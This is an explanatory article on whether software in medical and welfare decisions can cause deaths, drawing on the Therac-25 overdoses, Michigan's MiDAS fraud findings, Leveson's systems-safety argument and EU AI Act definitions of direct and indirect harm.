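# Can AI kill through medical or welfare decisions? Software errors, indirect harm and the safeguards against it

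## Automated decisions in health care and welfare

An automated decision system is software that uses fixed rules or machine learning to make or influence decisions about people. Hospitals use them to read scans and adjust doses, insurers to check whether a policy covers a treatment, and governments to determine who is eligible for a benefit and how much they receive. Most of these decisions are routine, but some determine whether a sick person gets treatment or a poor person has money for food, which raises the question of whether the software can cause deaths.

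"Lethal threat" can mean that a system is able to cause death, that it is likely to, or that it aims to. The question about medicine and welfare concerns ability and likelihood. A wrong or harsh output can lead to a death when people act on it, for example by stopping a claimant's payments, even if nobody designed the software to kill. One well-documented case is enough to show that a system can cause death. Showing that it is likely to requires counting how many decisions it made, how many were wrong, and how many people died who would otherwise have lived.

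Software rarely acts on people directly. It produces an output, such as a score, an alert, a sum of money or an instruction to a motor. A person, an organisation or a machine then acts on that output, and this act is the decision. The effect is what the decision changes in somebody's life, such as a larger dose, a cancelled operation or an empty bank account. Any death comes at the end of this chain, which can be broken at either link. For example, a radiologist may dismiss a false alarm before it changes a patient's treatment, or a sister may lend the rent after a benefit is stopped.

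An adverse decision refuses, reduces or ends treatment, cover or benefits, or demands repayment. It can cause harm even when it is correct. For example, a benefits office may apply the law correctly to a man with no other income and leave him unable to buy food. Software errors can also be harmless, as when a hospital computer produces wrong alerts all day but nurses check them. A count of software errors therefore misses some harms and includes errors that hurt no one. Even a wrongful refusal injures a person only when it leaves them exposed to something dangerous, such as an untreated infection. Safety engineers call the source of danger a hazard and the exposure to it a hazardous situation.

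### Four roles

Software errors can harm patients most directly when the software controls treatment. An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose without a nurse or doctor approving each change. A wearer who suspects a wrong dose can do a finger-prick test, suspend the pump and inject by hand. But they have to notice the problem in time, and low blood sugar impairs the judgement they need to do so. A complaint to the manufacturer or regulator comes later and mostly protects other users.

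When software only advises, a person decides whether to act on the advice. AI tools in English hospitals examine chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* describes them as a virtual "second pair of eyes" for the radiologist, who acts on the output and can reject it. The patient usually cannot tell which part of the report the software shaped, and can only ask for a second opinion or go back if the symptoms persist. Sometimes the advice goes straight to the patient. The health technology news site HTN describes a triage tool for the NHS App that collects people's symptoms, directs them to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care, and passes their answers to clinicians to help them prioritise patients. Someone with chest pain who is directed to a pharmacy can call an ambulance instead, but has to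 know enough to distrust the advice.

Health insurers use software to help decide whether to pay for care. When a doctor asks an insurer to approve an MRI scan, for example, a program compares the request with the policy's criteria, and the insurer's staff or another program then approves or refuses cover. The hospital and the patient decide how to proceed. If cover is refused, the patient can in principle still pay for the scan, but many cannot afford to. If the refusal was wrong, the doctor can send more evidence and the patient can appeal, first to the insurer and then, under many American policies, to an independent reviewer. The main weakness of these safeguards is delay, since a tumour can keep growing during an appeal.

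Automated systems also help decide who is entitled to benefits. A new claimant of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until the first regular payment. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a machine learning model scores these requests for fraud risk, and an employee decides every request it flags. The employee is not told the score or that the model flagged the case. A claimant who is refused an advance can apply again, and the refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

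The barristers' magazine Counsel lists several remedies in British law for benefit decisions more widely. Claimants can demand written reasons for any decision that carries a right of appeal and bring challenges under data protection, equality and human rights law. A 1998 statute lets the department use computers to make decisions but presumes that a human is responsible for them. These protections help only claimants who suspect that software contributed to the decision. As of September 2025, a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, listed nine known automated tools in welfare administration, and the charity rated six of them as low in transparency.

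### False positives and false negatives

Many of these systems flag cases that appear to have a particular feature, such as cancer, a fraudulent claim or a treatment that the policy does not cover. A false positive is a flagged case without the feature, and a false negative is a case with the feature that the system fails to flag.

Whether a false positive or a false negative endangers a person depends on the task. On a chest X-ray, a false positive leads to further tests and worry, while a false negative leaves a tumour undetected. In welfare fraud detection, the false positive is the more dangerous error because it can leave an honest claimant without money, whereas a false negative loses public funds. In health insurance, the labels depend on how the engineers framed the task. A wrongful refusal is a false positive if the system detects unnecessary treatment, but a false negative if it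 detects necessary treatment. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless its publisher states what counts as a positive and who bears each kind of error.

Designers can seldom eliminate both false alarms and missed cases, but they can reduce one by accepting more of the other. The model for Universal Credit advances, for example, scores each request, and staff review those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more requests from honest people.

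Published performance figures can leave it unclear how many honest people a model flags. The Department for Work and Pensions reports that its model is about three times as effective at finding risky requests as random selection. If 2 in 100 randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, about 6 in 100 flagged requests would be fraudulent and the other 94 would be honest. If the random rate were 20 in 100, about 60 in 100 flagged requests would be fraudulent and 40 would be honest. In a letter to MPs, the department said that it has no formal programme of random checks to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests. It also said that staff had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, against 1.4 million advances paid in 2024-25 alone. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the department collects data on false positives from such tools, the minister, Andrew Western (2025),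 in *Social Security Benefits*, cited the threefold figure and the department's fairness assessment but gave no false-positive count.

For honest claimants whose requests staff go on to approve, the delay appears small. The department puts the median at one day compared with requests that go through automatically. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and those matter more for anyone who has run out of food. A bigger problem is how the department defines a correct referral. Its statisticians count a flag as correct whenever an employee then refuses the payment, even if the model and the employee have both misjudged an honest claimant.

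Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's automated system, MiDAS, produced 62,784 findings of fraud by comparing two income figures. Human Rights Watch reports that the agency later reviewed the findings and judged about 44,000 of them, or 70%, to be wrong.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote in advance. One example is Universal Credit's savings limit, which disqualifies claimants who have more than £16,000. A program applies the rule to each case exactly as written, so anyone who can read the rule can predict the result.

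In machine learning, engineers supply past cases and a procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit those cases, rather than writing the rule by hand. The Department for Work and Pensions trained its advances model on earlier fraudulent requests, and the model scores new requests by how closely they resemble those. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) counts machine learning as AI but excludes if-then rules, reasoning that such rules do not infer how to generate their outputs.

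Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, observes that simple rules do well at screening for eligibility, while machine learning excels at finding patterns in data, so agencies use it to detect fraud. A faulty rule makes the same mistake in every case that meets its conditions, and an investigator who finds the faulty line can explain all the errors at once. With a learned model, the error rate is often higher for one group than for another, and no single line of code accounts for the difference. The Department for Work and Pensions found that its model was more likely to flag requests from some age groups even though those flags were less likely to be right, and it decided to retrain the model.

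Several of the best-documented failures in welfare involved simple rules or arithmetic. Zajko notes that officials and scholars often label simple automation "AI", and the cases in Human Rights Watch's submission on AI and welfare support this. Michigan's agency programmed MiDAS to treat any difference between the income reported by a claimant and by an employer as evidence of fraud. The system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and automatically made a finding of fraud if the claimant did not reply within ten days. In Ontario, benefits software took $32 a month from one client to recover an overpayment that had never happened. The Australian scheme that raised debts against former claimants also relied on comparing income figures and on a formula that ignored how earnings rise and fall.

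These cases are good evidence about what happens after a wrong output, whatever kind of software produced it. They show how a wrong output stops a payment when no employee checks it, how hard it is for a claimant to disprove an unexplained debt, and how far one fault can spread. Human Rights Watch reports that in Sweden, an error rate of 10 to 15 per cent in the automatic checking of jobseekers' activity reports may have led to 70,000 wrong decisions to withhold benefit.

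These cases are poor evidence about AI in the narrower sense. The Michigan case doesn't show how often a learned model errs, whether its errors are harder to spot, or whether staff trust it more than they trust a formula. A model trained on past investigations might have learned that most income discrepancies are innocent, and perhaps that would have prevented the whole affair. But the agency had also decided to treat silence as guilt, and a more accurate model would not have changed that rule.

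### The scale of use

In June 2026 the UK government reported that AI chest X-ray tools were available in half of England's NHS trusts and had helped more than 4 million patients get a faster diagnosis or all-clear. It set aside £20 million to bring the tools to every trust by 2029. "Available" may overstate how many trusts use them. Tanner (2025), in *A third of hospital trusts not yet using AI tools*, reported that an evaluation led by University College London had found 23 of 66 trusts in the national programme still without a working system 18 months after the contracts were due to be complete. The 4 million figure counts patients who got a result sooner and doesn't measure how many of the results were wrong.

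American hospitals report a wider range of uses. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed an official survey in which 71% of hospitals said that they used predictive AI within their patient records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The term covered both machine learning and traditional statistical models that classify people or score their risks. Among the hospitals that used it, about nine in ten did so to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and 45% to recommend treatments, almost the same share as in 2023. Its use for billing grew fastest, from 36% to 61%. About half of the hospitals replied to the survey. The data are now two years old, so the present figures are probably higher.

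Services Australia, which pays most Australian welfare benefits and also runs the public health insurance scheme and child support, publishes unusually detailed figures for a benefits agency. Its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27* (2025) reports more than 600 automated processes in October 2024, about 95% of them based on rules. Some process a claim with no employee involved, while others pass the steps that need judgement to an officer and then complete the claim automatically. *Automation and AI Working Group* (2026), an internal paper from October 2025 that the agency released under freedom of information law, counts 538 active automations, including some older, high-risk ones that may not match the legislation. The agency's automations that are not based on rules include software that reads scanned forms, a telephone system that uses AI to route calls, and chatbots.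 Its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, as revised in May 2026, states, "We do not use AI to process claims."

The British National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) records that the Department for Work and Pensions had one machine learning model in use and four more in development or testing.

Totals like these count processes rather than decisions, so a program that copies an address between screens counts the same as one that refuses a claim. They also cover only what agencies choose to disclose. The Australian information commissioner's office reviewed 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that 17% disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. For 74%, public records did not show whether they used the technology.

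## Software errors and physical harm

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has worked on software safety for over 40 years, argued in a February 2020 column that software is not unsafe in itself. She reasoned that physical injury usually takes physical energy, such as the heat of a fire or the impact of a crash, and that software releases no energy. It only emits signals, which a machine or a person may turn into a physical effect. On this view, only the whole system, including the software, whatever it controls and the people around it, can be safe or unsafe.

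Leveson also gave a reason that doesn't depend on energy, which is that whether code causes harm depends on the system it runs in. Guidance software that worked safely on the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it on the Ariane 5. She compares this to firing a gun, which works equally well in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but is dangerous in the mall because of the surroundings.

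Other specialists hold much the same view. In response to the column's main argument, Jackson, Millett and colleagues said that the US National Academies report they edited had already identified the same misconceptions about software. They also complained that the column had attributed to them an approach they did not support, and Leveson apologised.

### Faults and hazards in medical-device standards

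Medical device manufacturers use a similar distinction. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the main international standard on the risks of such devices, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. IEC's *Medical device software* (2009), which gives guidance on applying the standard to software, adds that software is not itself a hazard but may contribute to hazardous situations. This may happen because programmers made a mistake in the code, or because they followed a specification whose writers did not foresee how the software would respond to some input.

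In an example from the Johner Institute, which advises device manufacturers, a software fault makes a screen display the wrong medicine. The wrong medicine is the hazard, taking it is the hazardous situation, and the allergic shock that follows is the harm. The software fault is the root cause, several steps before the harm. A nurse who notices the wrong name on the screen can stop the sequence before anyone takes the medicine.

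However, the line between a fault and a hazard is partly a convention. The institute says that the fault, the wrong display and the wrong medicine all meet ISO's literal definition of a hazard, since each is a potential source of harm. Many companies therefore use a narrower definition, in which the hazard is the last cause before the hazardous situation. This helps engineers agree on where to put a safeguard, but a fault earlier in the sequence isn't necessarily less dangerous.

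These standards cover only some of the systems that make decisions about people. BSI, the British standards body, says the software guidance could be used for any health-care software, whether or not it counts as a medical device. A program that calculates welfare benefits is not health-care software, so the guidance does not cover it. A companion guide on machine learning, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI.

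### The Therac-25 overdoses

The classic case of software faults leading to deaths is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits, letters and regulators' files to reconstruct six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

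The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours it used a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe strength. For deeper tumours it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target, which converted it into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out and weakened the X-rays. The equipment for both modes sat on a turntable that the computer rotated into place. A third position held a mirror for lining up the patient with a light, and the beam was meant to stay off while the turntable was there. If the computer fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

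Earlier machines guarded against this with hardware interlocks, physical devices that keep the beam off unless the right equipment is in place. AECL replaced many of them with software checks. Its March 1983 safety analysis apparently left out programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

At the time, doctors measured radiation doses in rads. A typical single dose was about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body would kill about half the people exposed. In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during treatment after breast cancer surgery. The hospital physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. She lost a breast and the use of an arm. When the physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading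 the beam, its engineers told him this was impossible.

Seven weeks later, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and kept pressing it until the machine stopped accepting the command. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November. Had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation.

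AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machines anyway and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. In December 1985 a woman treated in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff did not believe the machine had overdosed her, partly because of that figure, and AECL assured them in writing that an overdose was impossible. She survived with some scarring and a minor disability.

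The two accidents in Tyler, Texas, revealed a coding fault. On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one prescribed. She pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The operator didn't know, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The patient became paralysed in both legs and one arm, and died five months after the accident.

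On April 11 the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face. The man died three weeks later. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to reproduce the error and found that it occurred only when someone edited the prescription quickly. An AECL engineer reported that he couldn't reproduce it, and Hager explained that the engineer had to type faster.

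Leveson and Turner traced the fault through the program. After the operator entered the prescription, one routine set the beam's strength and then adjusted several magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program was meant to check for edits during this time, but a coding error made it stop after the first part of the delay. If the operator changed X-rays to electrons after that, the beam kept its X-ray settings, but a separate routine moved the turntable to the electron position. The software apparently never checked whether the two settings matched. The resulting beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the sensors, so the screen showed too low a dose.

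A different fault caused the second Yakima accident, on January 17, 1987. According to the University of Washington's *Software Can Kill*, the patient was due to receive 86 rads, 79 as treatment and the rest from two small exposures to check his position. He probably received 8,000 to 10,000. While the machine was being set up, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter's maximum was 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, with the turntable still in the mirror position.

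The man died in April from complications of the overdose. He already had terminal cancer, and his survivors alleged in a lawsuit that the overdose had made him die sooner. Overdoses therefore contributed to three deaths. The investigators could not establish which software faults, if any, had caused the other three accidents.

In February 1987, the US and Canadian regulators told AECL to advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL corrected the known faults and added hardware safeguards, including a turntable interlock and a circuit that shuts off the beam after one dangerous pulse. The hardware also protected patients against faults that nobody had found yet.

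### The same fault in the Therac-20

The Therac-20, an earlier machine, contained the same software fault that led to the deaths in Tyler. The University of Chicago used one to teach radiotherapy students. Frank Borger, a physicist there, noticed that fuses and breakers kept tripping when a new class started, sometimes three times a week, and that the problem then disappeared for months. After hearing about the Therac-25, he found that the students' unusual ways of correcting entries were triggering the fault. No patient was in danger, because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that stopped the beam from turning on.

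This is strong evidence for Leveson's view that safety depends on the whole system, but the faulty software was still a cause. The Tyler patients died because the code was faulty and the machine had no interlock to contain the fault. Fixing the code or adding an interlock would probably have saved them.

The two machines also show the difference between reliability and safety. Reliable software does what it should nearly every time, while a safe system doesn't hurt people. Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, notes that the Therac-25 software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL assumed it was safe because it was reliable. The Therac-20 in Chicago kept shutting down when new students used it, which made it less reliable but kept the beam off.

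### Harm from software that works as specified

Software can also cause harm without any coding error if it correctly carries out a dangerous instruction. The Boeing 737 MAX had a control system, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. Agarwal's *ISO 14971 Basic Concepts* describes how a faulty sensor activated MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down as the pilots tried to pull up, until the plane crashed. The software seems to have done what its designers specified. In *Correctness by Construction*, Ladkin (2020) agreed with other safety engineers that more software testing would not have found the problem. Testers usually check whether a program meets its requirements, so they can easily miss a requirement that is itself dangerous.

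Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake when it decided to treat a claimant's silence as evidence of fraud. Software that implemented that rule perfectly could still produce thousands of false fraud findings.

Leveson thinks flawed requirements cause nearly all software-related accidents. In a 2020 column, she wrote that she had seen hundreds of such accidents over 40 years, and that none had involved faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier work. In 1993, Leveson and Turner described the Therac-25 accidents as "fairly unique in having software coding errors involved". *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) attributed "nearly all" software accidents to flawed requirements, which still left room for exceptions.

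The statements of 1993 and 2020 are consistent only because of the words "correct, complete and safe". The Therac-25's requirements were arguably incomplete, since they did not call for enough independent protection against software errors. If so, its coding faults do not count against the claim. But once investigators know what went wrong, they can blame almost any accident on a missing requirement, which makes the claim very difficult to disprove. The counter at Yakima is especially hard to reconcile with the claim, because the program was meant to check the turntable before firing and a simple coding error sometimes caused it to skip that check.

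The weaker claim that flawed requirements cause most software accidents, and coding errors cause some, is more convincing. The evidence for it still comes largely from the accidents Leveson studied, which are not a random sample. But the claim fits several of the welfare failures described earlier, where software applied a bad rule to everyone who met its conditions.

### Deaths without a release of energy

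The premise about energy works well for radiation machines and aircraft, but much less well for decisions about money and care. A person can die because they have no food or because nobody treats an infection, and no machine releases energy in either case. Even if starvation counts as a matter of energy because the body runs out of it, software can contribute without releasing any, by sending a signal that stops a payment and so helps cut off the person's food.

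These deaths are consistent with Leveson's premise, which was only that injury *usually* requires energy. But they mean that the premise can't be used to show that benefits or insurance software is harmless. Safety engineers' definitions are broad enough to include such deaths. ISO's definition of harm doesn't mention energy, and the Johner Institute lists delayed treatment as a hazard. Castor (2020) reports that Leveson, in a keynote that year, defined an accident as any undesired and unplanned event that results in loss, including loss of life.

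Software that is not unsafe in itself can still pose a threat in use. By Leveson's reasoning, a gun is not unsafe in itself either, because the danger depends on where someone fires it, but guns still pose a threat in a crowded mall. A benefits system should likewise be judged by how dangerous it is when connected to real payments and claimants, some of whom have no savings.

Leveson has a good reply to this objection, because her "system" was never limited to machinery. She says in her 2020 column that people and organisations can be controllers too, and that a good safety model should include social controls. A controller, as she describes it, compares the state of a process with a goal and then acts to change that state. Accidents most often happen when the controller's picture of the state is wrong, as when a pilot doesn't realise that the plane is stalling. A benefits agency fits this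 description. If its records show income that a claimant never received, it may wrongly stop a payment, even though stopping it would be right if the records were accurate.

This reply keeps the claim that safety belongs to the whole system, but it makes the premise about energy unnecessary. Once the system includes the law, the agency's staff, the appeals process and the claimant's family, it is also harder to say how much the software contributed to a death, and easier for each organisation involved to blame another.

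When an interlock shuts off the beam in a radiation machine like the Therac, the patient usually loses only a little time, but when a benefits system shuts down, people stop getting paid. Engineers therefore can't make a benefits system safe simply by having it stop whenever something looks wrong. A safer default may be to keep paying while somebody investigates, even though this costs the agency money when the suspicion turns out to be right.

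### Multiplying probabilities along a pathway

Since most errors don't hurt anyone, the number of deaths depends on how often each step in the pathway leads to the next. Take an illustrative example with invented figures. A system makes 10 million decisions, and 1% of them are wrong. Nobody corrects 5% of the wrong decisions in time, and 0.1% of those uncorrected errors cause a death. The expected number of deaths is

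10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 5.

In other words, 5,000 of the 100,000 wrong decisions go uncorrected, and 5 people die. That is one death for every 2 million decisions, so the risk from any single decision is small. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Uncorrected errors | Expected deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 5,000 | 5 |
| 2% of decisions are wrong, not 1% | 10,000 | 10 |
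| 20% of errors go uncorrected, not 5% | 20,000 | 20 |
| 1% of uncorrected errors are fatal, not 0.1% | 5,000 | 50 |
| The system makes 100 million decisions, not 10 million | 50,000 | 50 |

Because the figures are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the number of deaths. An agency that can't halve its software's error rate can save just as many lives by halving the share of errors that go uncorrected, which here means correcting 97.5% of them instead of 95%. A safeguard that catches every dangerous error, as the Therac-20's circuits did with the Tyler fault, prevents all deaths from those errors, however often they occur.

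The calculation underestimates deaths if the same people are at higher risk at every step. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 people who receive wrong decisions are frail, and that an uncorrected error would kill 1% of them and none of the others. The average risk of death from an uncorrected error is then 0.1%. Suppose also that frail people find it harder to appeal, so 20% of their errors go uncorrected, compared with about 3.3% for everyone else. The average share of errors left uncorrected is then 5%. Multiplying these averages gives 5 deaths, but 2,000 frail people have uncorrected errors and 20 of them die. The calculation should instead use the death rate among people whose errors went uncorrected, which here is 0.4%.

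Software errors also tend to cluster. *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis* notes that software failures always occur under the same circumstances, unlike the random failures of worn-out parts. An average error rate of 1% could therefore mean years of nearly perfect decisions followed by a faulty update that affects thousands of people in a day. The example also leaves out deaths from decisions that correctly applied a harmful rule.

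AECL's figures show how misleading such calculations can be when the inputs are guesses. Leveson suspects that the company calculated its 100,000-fold improvement by multiplying the failure rates of a switch and other safeguards as if they were independent, and by ignoring the software. She argues that nobody can give a meaningful probability for a specific software flaw. The IEC likewise advises manufacturers to judge most software risks only by how severe the possible harm is.

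That advice makes sense for a new radiation machine, where one unforeseen fault can kill. It is less helpful for a benefits system that has already made millions of decisions, because almost any of them could in principle contribute to a death. The agency running such a system can estimate its error rate by checking a random sample of past decisions, then find out how many of the mistakes were corrected and how long that took. The fatality rate is much harder to measure, since deaths are rare and often have several causes.

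## Direct and indirect harm

Under European Union law, a death counts as a serious incident whether a medical device led to it directly or indirectly. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also uses the phrase "directly or indirectly". Including indirect harm matters because much of the software that influences decisions about people, such as a program that reads scans, can hurt someone only through what others do with its output.

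### Definitions in use

The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of representatives from every member state, publishes non-binding guidance on the meaning of "indirect harm". Its *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023) describes indirect harm as the consequence of a medical decision, action or failure to act that is based on a device's results. Its examples included misdiagnosis, delayed treatment and the absence of treatment. A misdiagnosis isn't itself an injury, since a doctor may correct it before it affects the patient. MDCG's November 2024 revision instead called these events "potential sources of indirect harm" (new passages reproduced in Casus Consulting, 2024).

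The revision also covers in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood outside the body. These devices mostly don't act on the patient's body, so MDCG expects most of the harm from them to come from medical decisions based on wrong results. With a self-test, the patient makes that decision. If a home glucose meter reads too high and a woman with diabetes injects too much insulin as a result, her injury is indirect because she chose the dose. If an automated pump had delivered the insulin based on the same reading, without her confirmation, the injury would have been direct.

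Manufacturers don't have to file a separate report on every wrong test result that hurts someone. A manufacturer may document in advance how often its test will be wrong, provided that the benefits to patients justify the errors. MDCG calls these errors "expected erroneous results", and manufacturers report them as trends rather than one by one. A patient could therefore die after a false negative without anyone filing an individual report on the death.

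The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a broader definition that isn't limited to medicine. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* quotes it in full. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health, the OECD calls it a serious AI incident. It uses "AI hazard" for an event that could have led to harm but didn't, which differs from what safety engineers mean by a hazard.

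Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The OECD's definition includes harm from the use of an AI system, even if the system works as intended. The AI Act's definition requires an incident or a malfunction, and the Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how the system performs. On that reading, if benefits software correctly applied a harsh rule and contributed to a death, the death could count as a serious AI incident under the OECD's definition but not as a serious incident under the Act.

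The Act also defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, which probably excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. A European agency that copied Michigan's unemployment system might therefore have no serious incidents to report under the Act, even if the system harmed many people.

### The but-for test

The Commission's draft uses a version of the but-for test to decide whether an AI system led to a harm. An incident is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The draft states that causation can be indirect and gives two medical examples. In one, an AI system analyses a scan incorrectly, and a doctor who relies on the analysis makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient. In the other, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition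 that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

To apply the test to the second example, investigators have to ask whether the doctor would have found the condition if the software had classed the patient correctly, and whether treatment would then have prevented the harm. If the doctor never looked at the software's result, or if the condition was already untreatable, the patient would have suffered the same harm without the error, so the error did not cause it.

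The words "in its concrete form" matter when a patient was already going to die soon. The man whom the Therac-25 overdosed in Yakima in January 1987 had terminal cancer, but without the overdose he would not have died that April from the effects of radiation. On a natural reading of the draft, the overdose caused his death even if it shortened his life by only a few months.

More than one event can pass the but-for test, as the coding fault and the missing interlock both do for the deaths in Tyler. Likewise, a software error can still be a but-for cause of an injury when a doctor's mistake is one too. The test doesn't divide responsibility between the causes.

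The but-for test can also miss causes. Suppose two programs each wrongly reject the same request for treatment, and either rejection is enough to prevent the treatment. If only one program had made the error, the treatment would still have been stopped, so neither error passes the test, even though the patient went untreated because of them. An investigator can avoid this result by treating the two errors as one event, but then has to decide which errors to group together.

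Another difficulty arises when treatment only sometimes works. If 100 people die after software misses their disease, prompt treatment might have saved 40 of them, though nobody can tell which 40. Each person would probably have died even with treatment, so under a test based on what would *probably* have happened, none of the deaths would count as caused by the software, although it caused about 40. The Commission's draft doesn't settle the matter, because it uses both "reasonably likely" and the stricter "more probable". A 40% chance of survival might be enough for "reasonably likely" but not for "more probable".

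The looser wording makes more sense for deciding whether to report an incident, because reports are meant to warn regulators early and a false alarm does much less harm than a missed pattern of deaths. Under MDCG's guidance, for example, manufacturers should report a serious incident if they cannot reasonably exclude the device as a contributory cause, and in complex cases they should assume that it may have contributed. The AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, requires a report once the provider, usually the developer, has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". None of these thresholds would be suitable for convicting someone of a crime or for counting deaths.

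The Commission's draft covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, but leaves out harm from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. Many user errors are predictable, however. Operators of the Therac-25 routinely pressed the key to proceed after an error message, so a manufacturer could hardly call it unexpected when one of them did so during an overdose. Doctors' tendency to accept a plausible computer result is also well known, and both of the draft's medical examples depend on a doctor being misled. The exclusion would make more sense if, for example, a doctor entered another patient's scan by mistake, though even then a confusing screen might have made the mistake foreseeable. MDCG's guidance counts errors that result from a device's ergonomic features as incidents.

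The draft's medical examples may rarely lead to injury reports under the AI Act. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries are reported under the separate rules on medical devices, and software that analyses scans for diagnosis is usually a medical device.

The test could still change, because the European Commission does not appear to have issued a final version of its guidance. It published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Act had required it to issue the guidance by 2 August. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka) wrote after the EU amended the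 Act in July 2026, still lists the document as a draft and gives December 2027 as the earliest date for the reporting duty.

### Four meanings of "direct"

The legal texts don't define "directly", and people use the word in at least four ways. It can mean that something physically touches the victim or releases energy into their body. It can mean that no human decision comes between the output and the injury. It can mean that the injury follows quickly. Or it can mean that the same output would injure almost anyone in almost any circumstances.

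MDCG mixes these meanings. Its 2023 guidance refers to devices that do not "directly (or instantly)" lead to injury, which treats directness as speed. Its definition for diagnostic devices refers to harm that the device has not "physically and directly caused", which suggests contact, and contrasts harm by contact with harm that follows from a decision. The table applies each meaning to six typical cases.

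| Case | Physical contact or energy? | No human decision in between? | Little delay? | Little dependence on other conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation overdose | Yes, from the beam | Yes, nobody chose the dose delivered | Injury at once, but death weeks or months later | Yes, the dose would injure almost anyone |
| Wrong insulin dose from an automated pump | Yes, from the insulin | Yes | Usually minutes to hours | Partly: it depends on the size of the dose, recent meals and whether the wearer notices |
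| Surgeon misled by a navigation screen | Yes, but from an instrument in the surgeon's hand | No, the surgeon decides where to cut | Often seconds | Partly: it depends on what lies near the instrument and whether the surgeon notices |
| Missed cancer | No, the tumour does the damage | Usually no, a doctor relies on the result | Months or years | No: it depends on the tumour, later tests and whether treatment would have worked |
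| Refused rehabilitation stay | No | Usually no, the insurer's staff, the hospital or the family make further decisions | Days to months | No: it depends on the patient's money, care at home and chances on appeal |
| False debt | No | No, the person's response comes in between, even if software sends the demand | Weeks to years | No: it depends on savings, health and support |

Only the radiation overdose comes close to being direct in all four ways, and even there the deaths came later. The misled surgeon shows most clearly why the meanings need separating, because the patient may start bleeding within seconds even though a person chose where to cut. Conversely, an insulin pump that gives slightly too little insulin for years may slowly damage the wearer's eyes and kidneys without anyone having approved any of the doses.

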